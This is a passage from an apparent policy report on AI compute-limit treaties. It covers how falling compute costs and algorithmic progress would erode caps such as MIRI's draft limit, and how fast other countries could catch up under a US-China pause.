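To stay equally effective, a treaty that limits computing would have to keep lowering its cap and inspect smaller clusters. If the cap had to fall threefold each year, the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would shrink to one or two after two years. Barnett expects limits on computing to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model, and regards progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well.

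Falling costs help a state much less if it is trying to keep up with the leading developer. If both use the same methods, a tenfold gain in efficiency helps them equally. The leader's training runs also grow fivefold a year, so a state with a fixed number of chips would be 25 times further behind in computing power after two years.

Large developers may gain more than small ones from the same invention. Epoch AI cites an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. It is uncertain whether the advantage keeps growing in modern training runs, which are billions of times larger.

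The frontier also seems to be moving faster. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's records of how well 13 of its base models predict unseen code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

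If the United States and China stopped, the frontier would stop advancing, and other countries could catch up as better methods reduced the compute needed to match it. Mistral's main site can do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, an eighth of the frontier cap. Better methods would close that gap in about two years at the old rate of improvement, which agrees with Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long a two-country deal would last. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the gap would close in 11 months.
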